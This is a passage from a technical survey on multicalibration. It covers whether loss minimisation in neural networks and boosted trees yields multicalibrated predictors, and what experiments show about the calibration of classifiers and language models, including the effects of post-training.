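The first term on the right is at most twice the violation of the test c = Q(x) − P(x), and subtracting the second term cannot increase the total. So an estimator that passes every test has nearly the lowest error in the class. The equivalence holds because this class, unlike the class of linear functions, contains the corrected version of each of its members.

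## Whether minimising a loss makes a network pass the tests

The class of polynomial-time estimators contains the corrected version of each of its members, but the class of neural networks of a fixed size does not, because a correction needs extra computing units. In their 2023 paper on large networks, Błasiok and colleagues show that at most sizes a network with nearly the lowest loss still passes the tests that small networks can compute. Their result supports an argument that ordinary training produces multicalibrated networks, which rests on four premises:

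1. If a network fails a test that a small network can compute, some slightly larger network has a noticeably lower loss.
2. The lowest loss attainable at each size drops sharply at only a few sizes.
3. Training ends near the lowest loss for the network's size.
4. The loss on the training data is close to the loss on new cases.

Błasiok and colleagues prove the first two. The others depend on the training method and the data.

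### Absorbing a correction

Each node in these networks, called a ReLU unit, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. Suppose a predictor f has n nodes and a test c, which reads x and f(x), has k nodes. If f fails the test by β, replacing f with f + βc lowers the squared loss by at least β², as in the multicalibration algorithm.

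A single network with n + k + 2 nodes can compute this update. It runs the n nodes of f, feeds the prediction into the k nodes of c, and uses two more nodes to clip the sum z = f(x) + βc(x, f(x)) to the range from 0 to 1. The first computes how far z exceeds 1, and the second subtracts that excess from z and replaces negative results with 0.

Let OPT(n) be the lowest loss of any network with n nodes. It never rises with n, because a larger network can compute whatever a smaller one does. Call a size n unlucky if OPT(n) exceeds OPT(n + k + 2) by more than α. At any other size, suppose training ends within ε of OPT(n) and the network fails a test by β. The corrected network cannot have a loss below OPT(n + k + 2), so

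β² ≤ L(f) − OPT(n + k + 2) ≤ α + ε.

The network therefore passes every test of k nodes with tolerance √(α + ε).

Sizes that leave the same remainder on division by k + 2 form a path that moves up in steps of k + 2. From each unlucky size on a path to the next size on it, the loss falls by more than α. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so each path contains at most 1/α unlucky sizes. There are k + 2 paths, so there are at most (k + 2)/α unlucky sizes in all.

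With k = 1,000 and α = 0.0001, a perfectly trained network passes every test of 1,000 nodes with tolerance 0.01, except at no more than about 10 million sizes. The true number of exceptions is at most about 2.5 million, because one node can already output the constant 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25, so adding nodes can lower the loss by at most 0.25 in total. A designer who picks a size at random between one and a billion nodes is therefore unlikely to pick an exception. But the exceptions could all be small sizes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular network of a million nodes passes at this tolerance. Making the tolerance ten times stricter raises the limit on the number of exceptions a hundredfold.

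The argument holds even if no network comes close to the true probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues extend it to other proper losses, including cross-entropy.

A designer can avoid unlucky sizes by choosing the size and the weights together to minimise L(f) + αn/(k + 2). Adding k + 2 nodes raises the penalty by α, so any correction that lowers the loss by more than α also lowers the sum. A network within ε of the minimum therefore passes every test of k nodes with tolerance √(α + ε). In the example, a node must lower the loss by about one ten-millionth to offset its penalty, and a network with more than about 10 million nodes would have a penalty above 1, which is worse than having no nodes. Błasiok and colleagues compare the penalty to the cost of running a large model for many users.

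### Outcomes decided by a majority

Błasiok and colleagues do not know whether their bound on unlucky sizes is the best possible for networks, but they prove a matching lower bound, up to a constant factor, for juntas. A junta is a function that reads only a fixed set of the input's bits, and its size is the number of bits it reads.

Suppose the input consists of m random bits, where m is odd, and the outcome is 1 when most of them are 1. If a predictor reads only m − k of the bits, its predictions are independent of the other k. But the majority value of those k bits correlates with the outcome, so the predictor fails a test based on that value by more than √(k/m)/π.

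With 101 bits, any predictor that leaves out a bit fails the test for that bit by about 0.04, however well it uses the others. So all 101 sizes from 0 to 100 are unlucky at any tolerance slightly below 0.04, where the upper bound is a little over 600. In general, Błasiok and colleagues find at least k/(6π²α) unlucky sizes, which is within a factor of about 60 of the upper bound of k/α. Their proof for networks uses only the ability to absorb a correction. Juntas have this ability too, so a much better bound for networks would have to use another property.

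### Whether training reaches the lowest loss

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly computes the loss on a small batch of examples and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Błasiok and colleagues make no claim about SGD, and warn against concluding that optimising networks automatically makes them fair. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) calls the 2023 theorem non-constructive because it assumes that someone can minimise the loss over an intractable class.

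The theorem requires training to end very close to the minimum. In the example with α = 0.0001, a network whose loss is 0.01 above OPT(n) has a tolerance of 0.1 instead of 0.01. Nobody can check how close a large network is to the minimum, because OPT(n) is unknown.

Because auditing is hard, under the usual cryptographic assumption, no efficient training method can end near the lowest loss for its network's size on every data distribution. Small networks can compute parities, so such a method would find parities hidden in noisy data, which the assumption rules out.

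Gradient descent also fails on parities that other algorithms learn easily. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) study noise-free parities, which Gaussian elimination can identify from a modest number of examples. They write each bit as 1 or −1, so the parity of a set S of bits is the product of those bits. A network with one hidden layer of |S| + 1 units can compute this product exactly.

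Shoshani and Shamir study training that starts from random Gaussian weights and adds Gaussian noise at every step. The objective is the average product of the network's output and the parity, which is 0 for an uninformative network and 1 for a network that equals the parity. They prove that, with overwhelming probability, the absolute value of this average stays below e^(−|S|/18) unless the network, the noise or the number of steps is exponentially large in |S|. For a parity of 2,000 bits, with 2,001 hidden units, a million steps, and a standard deviation of 0.01 for both the initial weights and the noise, the bound is below 10⁻⁴⁸.

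Training fails because the gradient's signal is too weak. A hidden unit is active when a weighted sum of the bits is positive, and the gradient for its weights depends on the correlation between the parity and whether the unit is active. For randomly drawn weights, Shoshani and Shamir show that the squared correlation averages less than 6e^(−|S|/4), which is about 10⁻¹⁰ for 100 bits. Noise swamps a signal this weak, so the weights move at random. A unit that gives all the bits equal weight can have a much larger correlation, of order 1/√|S|, but training that starts from random weights almost never gets close to equal weights.

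The theorem for a whole hidden layer uses the average product as its objective, and the result for the squared loss covers only a single unit. The starting weights can also change the result. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD with small enough batches can learn parities in polynomial time from a specially constructed initial network that does not depend on the parity. The obstacle therefore concerns ordinary networks with ordinary starting weights.

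In the earlier example, where the outcome has probability 0.9 or 0.1 depending on a parity, the constant prediction 0.5 fails the parity test by 0.4. If the parity involves 2,000 bits, a network of a few thousand nodes could lower the loss from 0.25 to 0.09. The failed test is therefore a sign that the loss can be reduced, but gradient descent would have to find such a network.

### What a zero gradient guarantees

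Training can settle where the gradient is nearly zero without being near the lowest loss. Even then the network passes some tests. Suppose the last layer computes a weighted sum of features h₁(x), …, hₘ(x) plus a constant, and an S-shaped function called the sigmoid turns this sum, the logit, into a probability f(x). For the cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the weight on hⱼ is

E[hⱼ(x)(f(x) − y)].

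The absolute value of the cross-entropy loss's derivative with respect to the last-layer weight on hⱼ is the violation of the test hⱼ. If all these derivatives are zero, the network is multiaccurate for the features in its last layer, and if none exceeds 0.001 in absolute value, neither does any violation. Błasiok and colleagues credit Kim and co-authors (2019) with showing that retraining the last layer with cross-entropy gives this guarantee. Retraining only this layer is a convex problem because the features stay fixed, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

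Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, weakens the guarantee slightly. If training adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss, the violation for hⱼ at a zero gradient is 2λ|wⱼ|, where wⱼ is the weight on hⱼ. With λ = 0.001 and a weight of 3, the violation is 0.006.

The guarantee does not include calibration. In the two-bit example, a last layer with features a and b learns the same predictions as the linear fit, because the logits of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are evenly spaced, so it fails the same calibration test. A hidden unit that computes a + b − 1, which equals 1 only when both bits are 1, would supply the missing feature.

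Hidden layers add further tests. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit has its own constant. The derivative with respect to that constant is the unit's output weight times E[(f(x) − y)a(x)], where a(x) is 1 if x activates the unit and 0 otherwise. When the gradient is zero, the average prediction therefore matches the average outcome among the cases that activate each unit with a nonzero output weight. A network with 1,000 such units passes 1,000 of these group tests. But training determines the groups, and they need not resemble the ones a designer cares about. In the parity example, the gradient is tiny because the parity is nearly uncorrelated with every unit's group.

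### Gains from relabelling

Calibration tests are a more promising case, because the corrections only relabel the network's outputs. Networks cannot easily compute abrupt relabellings, so in their 2023 paper on proper losses Błasiok and colleagues consider only corrections f + η(f) in which η changes no faster than the prediction. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in squared loss that such a correction can achieve. The smooth calibration error is the largest violation of any test η(f(x)) with values between −1 and 1. They prove that

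(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

The left inequality follows from applying the usual update with the worst test. The right inequality holds because a correction η reduces the squared loss by 2E[η(f(x))(y − f(x))] − E[η(f(x))²], which is at most the first term.

For the linear fit, relabelling 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 as 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 is gradual enough to be allowed, so the post-processing gap is 0.01. The smooth calibration error is 0.02, much less than the ordinary violation of 0.1, because a gradual weight can differ by at most 0.4 between neighbouring predictions. By the inequality, the gap must lie between 0.0004 and 0.04.

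Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that well-trained networks should have a small gap. A few extra layers can compute a gradual relabelling, so if one would noticeably lower the loss on new cases, the developers could add the layers and train further. SGD may also make such a simple change by itself. This is easier to believe than the general premise about reaching the lowest loss, because the relabelling is a function of a single number, so finding it doesn't require searching through complicated functions of the input. The argument remains a heuristic and covers only calibration over the whole population.

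Later work proves parts of the heuristic. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) considers a learner that minimises the average squared loss on its training data plus λ times the squared norm of the predictor, a measure of its complexity. Suppose the norm is at most 1 and the class contains f + η(f) for every f in it. If training ends within ε of the minimum, the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most √(λ + ε). With λ = 0.01 and ε = 0, the bound is 0.1.

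Fujisawa and Futami then examine which kernel classes meet the closure condition. Kernel methods predict with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. The Laplace kernel, whose similarity falls exponentially with distance, meets the condition when the input is a single number, as when a learner recalibrates another model's scores, but not when the input has several numbers. The popular Gaussian kernel fails even with a single number. For the cases that fail, they prove a weaker bound that shrinks more slowly as the data grow.

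*Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) analyses gradient descent on networks with one very wide hidden layer, smooth units and fixed output weights. It assumes that a margin γ separates the two outcomes after a transformation set by the network's structure. Under one choice of settings, gradient descent brings both the smooth calibration error and the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions below ε after about 1/(γ²ε²) steps, given about 1/(γ²ε⁴) examples. For γ = ε = 0.1, this means 10,000 steps and a million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

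The proof bounds the calibration error by the average of |y − f(x)| on the training data. That average is small only when the network predicts nearly every training outcome with near certainty, and the margin makes this possible. In the two-bit example, patients with identical files have different outcomes, so there is no margin, and even the true probabilities have an average |y − p\*(x)| of 0.32. The theorem therefore establishes calibration where outcomes are almost predictable, but establishes little about the uncertain cases for which people want probabilities. Futami and Nitanda acknowledge that the margin assumption is strong, since calibration is a weaker requirement than accuracy.

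### Calibration of pretrained language models

The same reasoning about small corrections gives a result for language models, which learn a probability distribution over text in pretraining by minimising cross-entropy on a large collection of documents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses one calibration property of such a model to explain why it produces false statements.

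"Why Language Models Hallucinate" divides plausible strings of text into valid ones and errors. Let A be the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The paper defines δ as the absolute difference between the probability that the model's output falls in A and the probability that a training document does. In the terms of outcome indistinguishability, δ is the advantage of a single distinguisher, which accepts the strings in A.

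To see why pretraining should make δ small, multiply the model's probability for every string in A by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they still sum to 1. If the model gives A a total probability of q and training documents fall in A with probability r, the expected loss changes by

log(1 − q + sq) − r log s.

At s = 1 the derivative is q − r, whose absolute value is δ. If δ is above zero, a small rescaling could therefore lower the model's loss. Kalai and colleagues conclude that local optimisation should make δ small for any class of models that can approximate this rescaling.

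That condition is harder to meet than it seems. Language models usually produce text one token at a time, so raising the probability of every string in A means adjusting the probabilities at each step according to how likely the finished string is to be in A. The incentive to make this adjustment can also be small. If q = 0.30 and r = 0.35, the best rescaling lowers the expected loss by only about 0.006 for an entire document.

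A small δ has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose someone uses the same threshold to classify a mixture of half valid text and half random errors, calling a string valid when the model's probability is above it. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of errors among the model's own outputs is at least

2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of valid strings)/(number of errors) − δ.

With a misclassification rate of 20%, 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, and a δ of 0.01, at least 38% of the outputs are errors. A model that always answers "I don't know" avoids errors, but its δ is close to 1, because it puts all its probability on a string that is rare in the training data.

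This is calibration at only one threshold, which is far weaker than multicalibration. Even a model that gives every string the same probability has δ = 0. The derivation covers only pretraining, because later training stages that reward good answers do not minimise the same loss.

### From training data to new cases

A network that fits every training outcome exactly has y − f(x) = 0 throughout the training data, so it passes every test on that data. Its predictions for new cases can still be poor. Suppose 40% of a group of similar patients fall ill, with no pattern, and the network has memorised the outcomes. If it gives each new patient the outcome of the most similar old one, it predicts 1 for 40% of them and 0 for the rest. The average prediction is right, but 40% of patients fall ill whichever prediction they get. The test that is 1 when the network predicts 1 and −1 when it predicts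 0 has a violation of 0.48.

When the training set is large compared with the number of weights, standard bounds guarantee that any network near the lowest training loss is also near the lowest loss on new cases, so the theorem about unlucky sizes applies. In their paper on large networks, Błasiok and colleagues call this argument unsatisfactory because the known bounds are too loose to explain how networks behave in practice. They find the theorem more relevant when training makes a single pass through the data, as it does for most modern language models. Every batch is then new to the network, so SGD optimises the population loss directly.

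Futami and Nitanda show that the smooth calibration error on new cases exceeds the error on n training examples by at most a term of order 1/√n plus a term that grows with the complexity of the class of predictors. Training longer can lower the training error while raising the complexity term, and their results show this trade-off for both networks and kernel methods.

### Boosting with the prediction as an input

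Researchers can prove more about boosting, which builds a predictor by adding many small decision trees, each fitted to the remaining errors. For standard boosted trees, Futami and Nitanda show that the smallest smooth calibration error on the training data falls in proportion to 1/T over T rounds, without a margin. But their proof requires the depth of the trees to be at least the number of input features. With 30 features, such a tree can have a billion leaves, and the bound for new cases is useful only with far more than a billion examples.

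The trees need access to the current prediction to reach multicalibration. Jin and colleagues start from an existing predictor f₀ and fit a sum of trees with two levels of splits, which may use f₀(x) and group membership. This sum can add a different linear combination of group indicators at each predicted value, so one round of ordinary loss minimisation can make the corrections that earlier algorithms made separately for each combination of group and predicted value.

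Jin and colleagues' guarantee assumes loss saturation, meaning that running the procedure a second time would lower the loss by at most ε. The multicalibration error is then at most √ε, apart from rounding. For example, if the second run lowers the loss by 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01. Loss saturation serves the same purpose as the assumption that training ends near the lowest loss, but a user can check it by running the procedure again. Jin and colleagues report that it held on all their datasets. Retraining a slightly larger network and finding no gain would be weaker evidence, since gradient descent can miss an improvement that exists.

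*MCGrad* (2025), a method used at web scale, repeats the step many times. Each round fits a new ensemble of trees to the errors of the current predictor fₜ, with fₜ(x) as an extra input. If the fit is exact and the whole correction is added, the new predictor's errors are uncorrelated with any tree evaluated at the old predictions. But multicalibration requires them to be uncorrelated with any tree evaluated at the new predictions. *MCGrad* bounds the multicalibration error by how much the predictions change from one round to the next. It does not prove that this change shrinks to zero.

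Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) supply this step in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*. The ordinary theory of boosting does not apply because the inputs to the trees change every round, so their proof uses the argument that bounds the number of updates in the original multicalibration algorithm. If each fit is exact and the steps are small enough, every round lowers the training loss by at least a constant times the squared change in the predictions. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the sum of the squared changes is bounded, and the smallest change in T rounds is at most of order 1/√T. The multicalibration error on the training data shrinks at least as fast, so running a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound by a factor of ten.

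The predictor stops changing exactly when it passes all the tests on the training data. If the fits are only approximate, an error remains, proportional to the square root of the gap between each round's loss and the minimum. Haimovich and colleagues also prove that the changes shrink by a constant factor per round under a smoothness condition, which ordinary trees do not meet because their splits are abrupt.

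For new cases, they prove an error bound of order (p/n)^(1/6) for p possible trees and n examples, if the number of rounds grows like (n/p)^(1/3). With p = 1,000 and a billion examples, the number of rounds is about 100 and the error bound is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. They do not claim that the exponent is the best possible. The bound applies to the cross-entropy loss with exact fits, and it also requires trees whose outputs vary gradually with the prediction.

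Haimovich and colleagues ran experiments on five regression datasets, using ordinary trees and the squared loss. Over 20 rounds, the multicalibration error on the training data fell steadily towards zero. On held-out data, the error reached its minimum within two rounds for the three datasets with at most 2,000 examples, and around the sixth round for the two with more than 20,000. It then rose by up to about a third on the smaller datasets, so they recommend using held-out data to decide when to stop.

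## What has been measured in trained models

The theorem on large networks assumes that training ends near the lowest loss for the network's size, so only experiments can show how well ordinary models pass the tests. In the first broad study, *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues trained ten kinds of model on nine datasets and ran multicalibration algorithms on them more than 40,000 times.

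### Classifiers for tables, images and text

Hansen and colleagues trained logistic regression, naive Bayes, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests and small neural networks on five tables of data about income, bank marketing, credit card default, mortgage applications and medical visits. The other four datasets contain online comments, product reviews, photographs of faces and images of tissue. For these they used convolutional networks (ResNet and DenseNet), a vision transformer, and DistilBERT, a small language model.

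For each dataset they chose between 10 and 20 overlapping groups that a practitioner might want to protect, such as seniors, Black women or married people over 60. In the text data, a group might be all comments containing the word "Muslim" or all reviews containing the word "book". Every group made up more than 0.5% of its dataset.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is usually estimated by sorting predictions into bins. Hansen and colleagues mainly used a smoothed version, which averages over nearby predictions instead. They computed it within each group and reported the largest value, the worst-group error. Unlike the violation of a test, this number does not automatically shrink when the group is small.

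They compared each trained model with versions repaired by ordinary recalibration and by multicalibration. Ordinary recalibration relabels the outputs without regard to groups. Isotonic regression, for example, fits a rising step function to them. For multicalibration, they used the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and a family of algorithms that Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao introduced in 2023, which treat the problem as a two-player game. The table shows the worst-group errors on the medical data, which cover about 11,000 people.

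| Model | As trained | Isotonic regression | Hébert-Johnson algorithm | Haghtalab algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

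The first three models had an overall error of only about 0.02, and neither multicalibration algorithm improved their worst-group error by a statistically significant amount. The other three were poorly calibrated initially, and the Hébert-Johnson algorithm helped them considerably.

The 0.104 in every row suggests that the best setting of the algorithm gave all the training data to post-processing, so the starting model no longer mattered. The resulting predictor was right 83.5% of the time, against 86.4% for the neural network. Predicting "no" for everyone would be right about 83% of the time, since about 17% of the people have the outcome. Post-processing therefore lost most of what the better models had learned.

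Models that were already well calibrated improved by at most 0.01 on the income, marketing and credit data. They improved by between 0.03 and 0.07 on the mortgage data, perhaps because they were less well calibrated there. Naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees almost always improved by at least 0.05, although isotonic regression often improved them nearly as much.

Post-processing helped more on images and text, where the Hébert-Johnson algorithm lowered the worst-group error in five of six experiments. That error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 for a vision transformer on tissue images, and from 0.09 to 0.05 for a ResNet on product reviews, while accuracy dropped by about 2 points. For DistilBERT on online comments it fell from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reached 0.032 without using the groups.

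Post-processing also needs data that the model has not seen, which leaves less for training. For neural networks on the mortgage data, the worst-group error was lowest when 40% of the training data went to post-processing, but accuracy was then about 2 points lower than at 10%, where it was highest. When Hansen and colleagues reused the training data instead, many models on the credit data had worst-group errors 0.05 to 0.1 higher. The algorithms also needed a search over settings, which took one to two hours per model with 100,000 examples.

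They concluded that models that are calibrated without special effort tend to be multicalibrated too. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and had at most 90 million parameters, and each dataset had yes-or-no outcomes and at most 20 groups. The result agrees with the theorem on large networks but covers only a small part of it, because the theorem applies to every test that a small network can compute.

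### Finding groups from the features

A year later, *MCGrad* reported larger gains from a method in which the user names only the features to protect, such as age and country, and boosted trees find the groups. For example, a branch of a tree might select people over 60 in one country whose current prediction is below 0.3, if correcting their predictions lowers the loss.

The method holds out part of the data and stops before the first round that raises the loss on that part. If round one already raises that loss, the method returns the original model unchanged. Limiting the method to one round more than doubled the multicalibration error on six of eleven public datasets, and some datasets needed between 20 and 35 rounds.

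The measure of error here differs from that of Hansen and colleagues. For each group, it takes the largest total error over any range of predictions, as a share of the group, and divides this by the standard deviation that chance would produce if the predictions were right. The multicalibration error is the largest result across all the groups. Suppose all the predictions in a group are 0.5 and the outcome occurs 51% of the time. With 10,000 cases, the result is 2, about what chance might give. With a million cases, it is 20. The measure reflects the strength of the evidence for miscalibration, so a high value can come from a small gap in a large dataset.

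The table gives the average reduction in this error across the eleven datasets, which range from 11,000 to 3.2 million cases. The starting model was always logistic regression. The named groups are those of Hansen and colleagues, and the generated groups are many combinations of features.

| Method | Reduction over generated groups | Reduction over named groups |
|---|---|---|
| *MCGrad* | 56.1% | 54% |
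| Jin and colleagues' two-level trees | 11.9% | 51% |
| Hébert-Johnson algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

The last two tree-free methods and Jin and colleagues' trees did much better on the named groups than on the generated ones. Except for isotonic regression, these competitors received the named groups as input, so their corrections mostly did not extend to other groups. MCGrad received only the underlying features and did about equally well on both.

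It also lowered the cross-entropy loss by 10.4% on average. Part of this gain is probably because the starting model, logistic regression on the raw features, cannot represent many feature interactions that decision trees can. The method may therefore be learning a better model as well as repairing calibration. The gains would probably be smaller for the kinds of neural network that Hansen and colleagues found to be nearly multicalibrated already.

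Meta also tested the method on models in its own products. In online experiments with 27 models that already used Platt scaling, a standard recalibration that fits an S-shaped curve to the outputs, the new version performed significantly better on 24. On another platform, the method lowered the loss for 88.7% of 120 models. For the median model, it lowered the loss by 1.4% and halved the ECE. Meta's engineers examined a sample of the models that got worse and attributed most of the failures to mistakes in the data, such as training and test sets from different populations. These are Meta's own figures, and they cover loss, ranking and overall calibration, not how much the errors within groups fell.

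### The confidence of language models

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three ways a language model can express confidence: the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, the confidence it states in words, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated in one of these ways and badly calibrated in another. In each case, the outcome y is 1 if the answer is correct.

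In 2024, Detommaso and co-authors applied multicalibration to confidence scores for a language model's answers. They corrected the scores for every topic on which the scores were miscalibrated, without changing the model. Later experiments divide the questions in other ways.

One obvious way to divide the inputs is by language. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models from eight families, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on two multiple-choice benchmarks, one covering 15 languages and the other 122. They took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. The table gives the ECE in percentage points for four of the models on the smaller benchmark.

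| Model | English | Average of other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 |

Seven of the eight models were better calibrated in English than in other languages, and Olmo3 was poorly calibrated in every language. LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in all languages. Applying the same correction to LLaMA3's confidence in every language would therefore worsen its good calibration in English.

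Low calibration error did not always mean useful confidence. LLaMA3's error was lower in Yoruba, at 8.2 points, than in any other language except English, but it answered only 27.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Reporting about 25% confidence on every question would also be well calibrated in Yoruba.

Zhou and colleagues also computed confidence from the model's earlier layers. In English, calibration improved up to the last layer, but in nearly all other languages it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3. They suggest that training centred on English reshapes the last layers at the expense of other languages. Their best method chooses layers separately for each language and can also recalibrate each language separately. Treating each language separately is enough because the language groups do not overlap.

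The groups on which a model is miscalibrated may not match any label people would think of. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) search for such groups by training a small network to place questions with similar errors close together. They average the error y − f(x) over each question's neighbours. A penalty keeps the network from isolating single questions, whose errors are mostly chance. The search corresponds to the auditor in the multicalibration algorithm. They check its findings on separate test data.

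One study tested 12 language models that had only been pretrained on four benchmarks each, for 48 combinations. Each combination had one region where the model seemed overconfident by more than 0.05 and another where it seemed underconfident by more than 0.05. In 18 combinations, the worse region's calibration error was at least 0.06 higher than that of the whole test set. This region contained 41% of the test questions on average, so the errors were not confined to rare cases. A region of that size with an error of 0.06 corresponds to a test with a violation of about 0.025 (0.41 × 0.06).

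Isotonic regression and temperature scaling, which rescales all of a model's logits by one number, improved overall calibration but often made it worse on questions where the model was already well calibrated. Both methods treat questions with the same confidence alike, so they cannot raise the confidence on one and lower it on another. Corrections based on the learned regions avoided worsening calibration on the well-calibrated questions.

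The reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also define groups. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, built a predictor of whether an answer from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, is correct. Another language model answered yes-or-no questions about each chain of thought, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. Each question defined a group, and the predictor also used groups based on topic.

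Errors can cancel within a topic. In one example, a predictor multicalibrated only for topics gave 87 answers about computer security a confidence between 70% and 80%. Of these, 74.7% were correct, so the predictor looked calibrated. But only 17 of the 34 answers whose chain of thought included several plausible answers were correct, compared with 48 of the other 53. The average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

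The next table gives the average squared loss on new questions from four benchmarks.

| Predictor | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Recalibrated without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Multicalibrated for topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Multicalibrated for chain-of-thought groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
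| Multicalibrated for both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the chain-of-thought groups lowered the loss by between 4.5% and 15.0% compared with using topic groups alone. Most of the improvement over the initial score came from ordinary recalibration, which used no groups. On PopQA, topic groups were more useful than chain-of-thought groups, so the best groups depend on the questions.

Fedorova and colleagues stress that a chain of thought need not faithfully describe the model's computation for this to work, as long as it is statistically related to the errors. They never use the predictor's scores to train the language model, since such training might teach it to write reasoning that earns a high score. The method needs answers from the same domain that are already marked right or wrong, and a predictor fitted to one benchmark did less well on the others.

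### Whether post-training damages calibration

After pretraining, developers adapt a language model with examples of good answers, human ratings or rewards for correct solutions. In a position paper without new experiments, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that this post-training usually harms calibration. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which documented the effect for human feedback. They also cite Kalai and colleagues' point that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so models score better by guessing. In recent experiments on reinforcement learning, the effect on calibration depended on the algorithm and the reward.

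Several of them concern group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason. It samples a group of answers to one question and gives each a reward. It then subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the answers with positive results more likely.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to forecast random outcomes, including the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the forecasts overconfident, while two other reinforcement learning methods gave well-calibrated ones. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation fixed the overconfidence.

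A simple case shows how the division can cause it. Suppose an event has probability 0.7, the model's forecasts are all close to 0.7, and the reward is minus the squared loss. When the event happens, the reward rises by 0.6 per unit of increase in the forecast. When it does not, the reward falls by 1.4 per unit. Weighted by probability, both effects have size 0.42, so they cancel and the forecasts stay at 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size, so the forecasts are pushed upwards 70% of the time and equally strongly downwards 30% of the time, and they drift towards 1. Absolute loss gives a forecaster the same incentive.

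The evidence is less clear when the correct answer is not random. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which minimises cross-entropy on correct answers. It tests Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on two sets of common-sense questions and two sets of prompts to classify as safe or unsafe. The table gives the ECE of the largest model, in percentage points.

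| Test | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 16.8 | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 7.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.3 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| XSTest | 15.5 | 6.8 | 13.5 |

In all 12 combinations of model size and test, GRPO had a lower ECE than the starting model and a higher one than supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning raises calibration error. The starting models were extremely overconfident and remained so after GRPO. When a model is almost certain of every answer, its ECE is close to its error rate, so greater accuracy lowers the ECE even if confidence stays the same. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the largest model was wrong 16.2% of the time after GRPO and had an ECE of 14.8 points.

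Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the reasoning that precedes the answer. This reasoning usually determines the final choice before the model writes it, so the model gives that choice a probability near 1 even when the reasoning is unsound. Reinforcement learning can only favour outputs that the model sometimes produces, and the model rarely produces a calibrated final probability. Yaldiz and colleagues changed the training objective to adjust this probability directly, which lowered the ECE by up to 9 points while maintaining accuracy.

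Other work measures whether right answers receive more confidence than wrong ones, which is a different property from calibration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that GRPO raised the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to its responses and narrowed the gap in probability between correct and incorrect ones. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a similar loss of separation on mathematical problems and proposes a training method that accounts for the model's uncertainty. By contrast, *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used differences in the model's own confidence as the reward and improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

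Reinforcement learning can therefore damage calibration, leave it poor or improve it. These experiments used small models and measured calibration over whole benchmarks, so they do not show how post-training changes the errors in particular groups.

### What an audit can show

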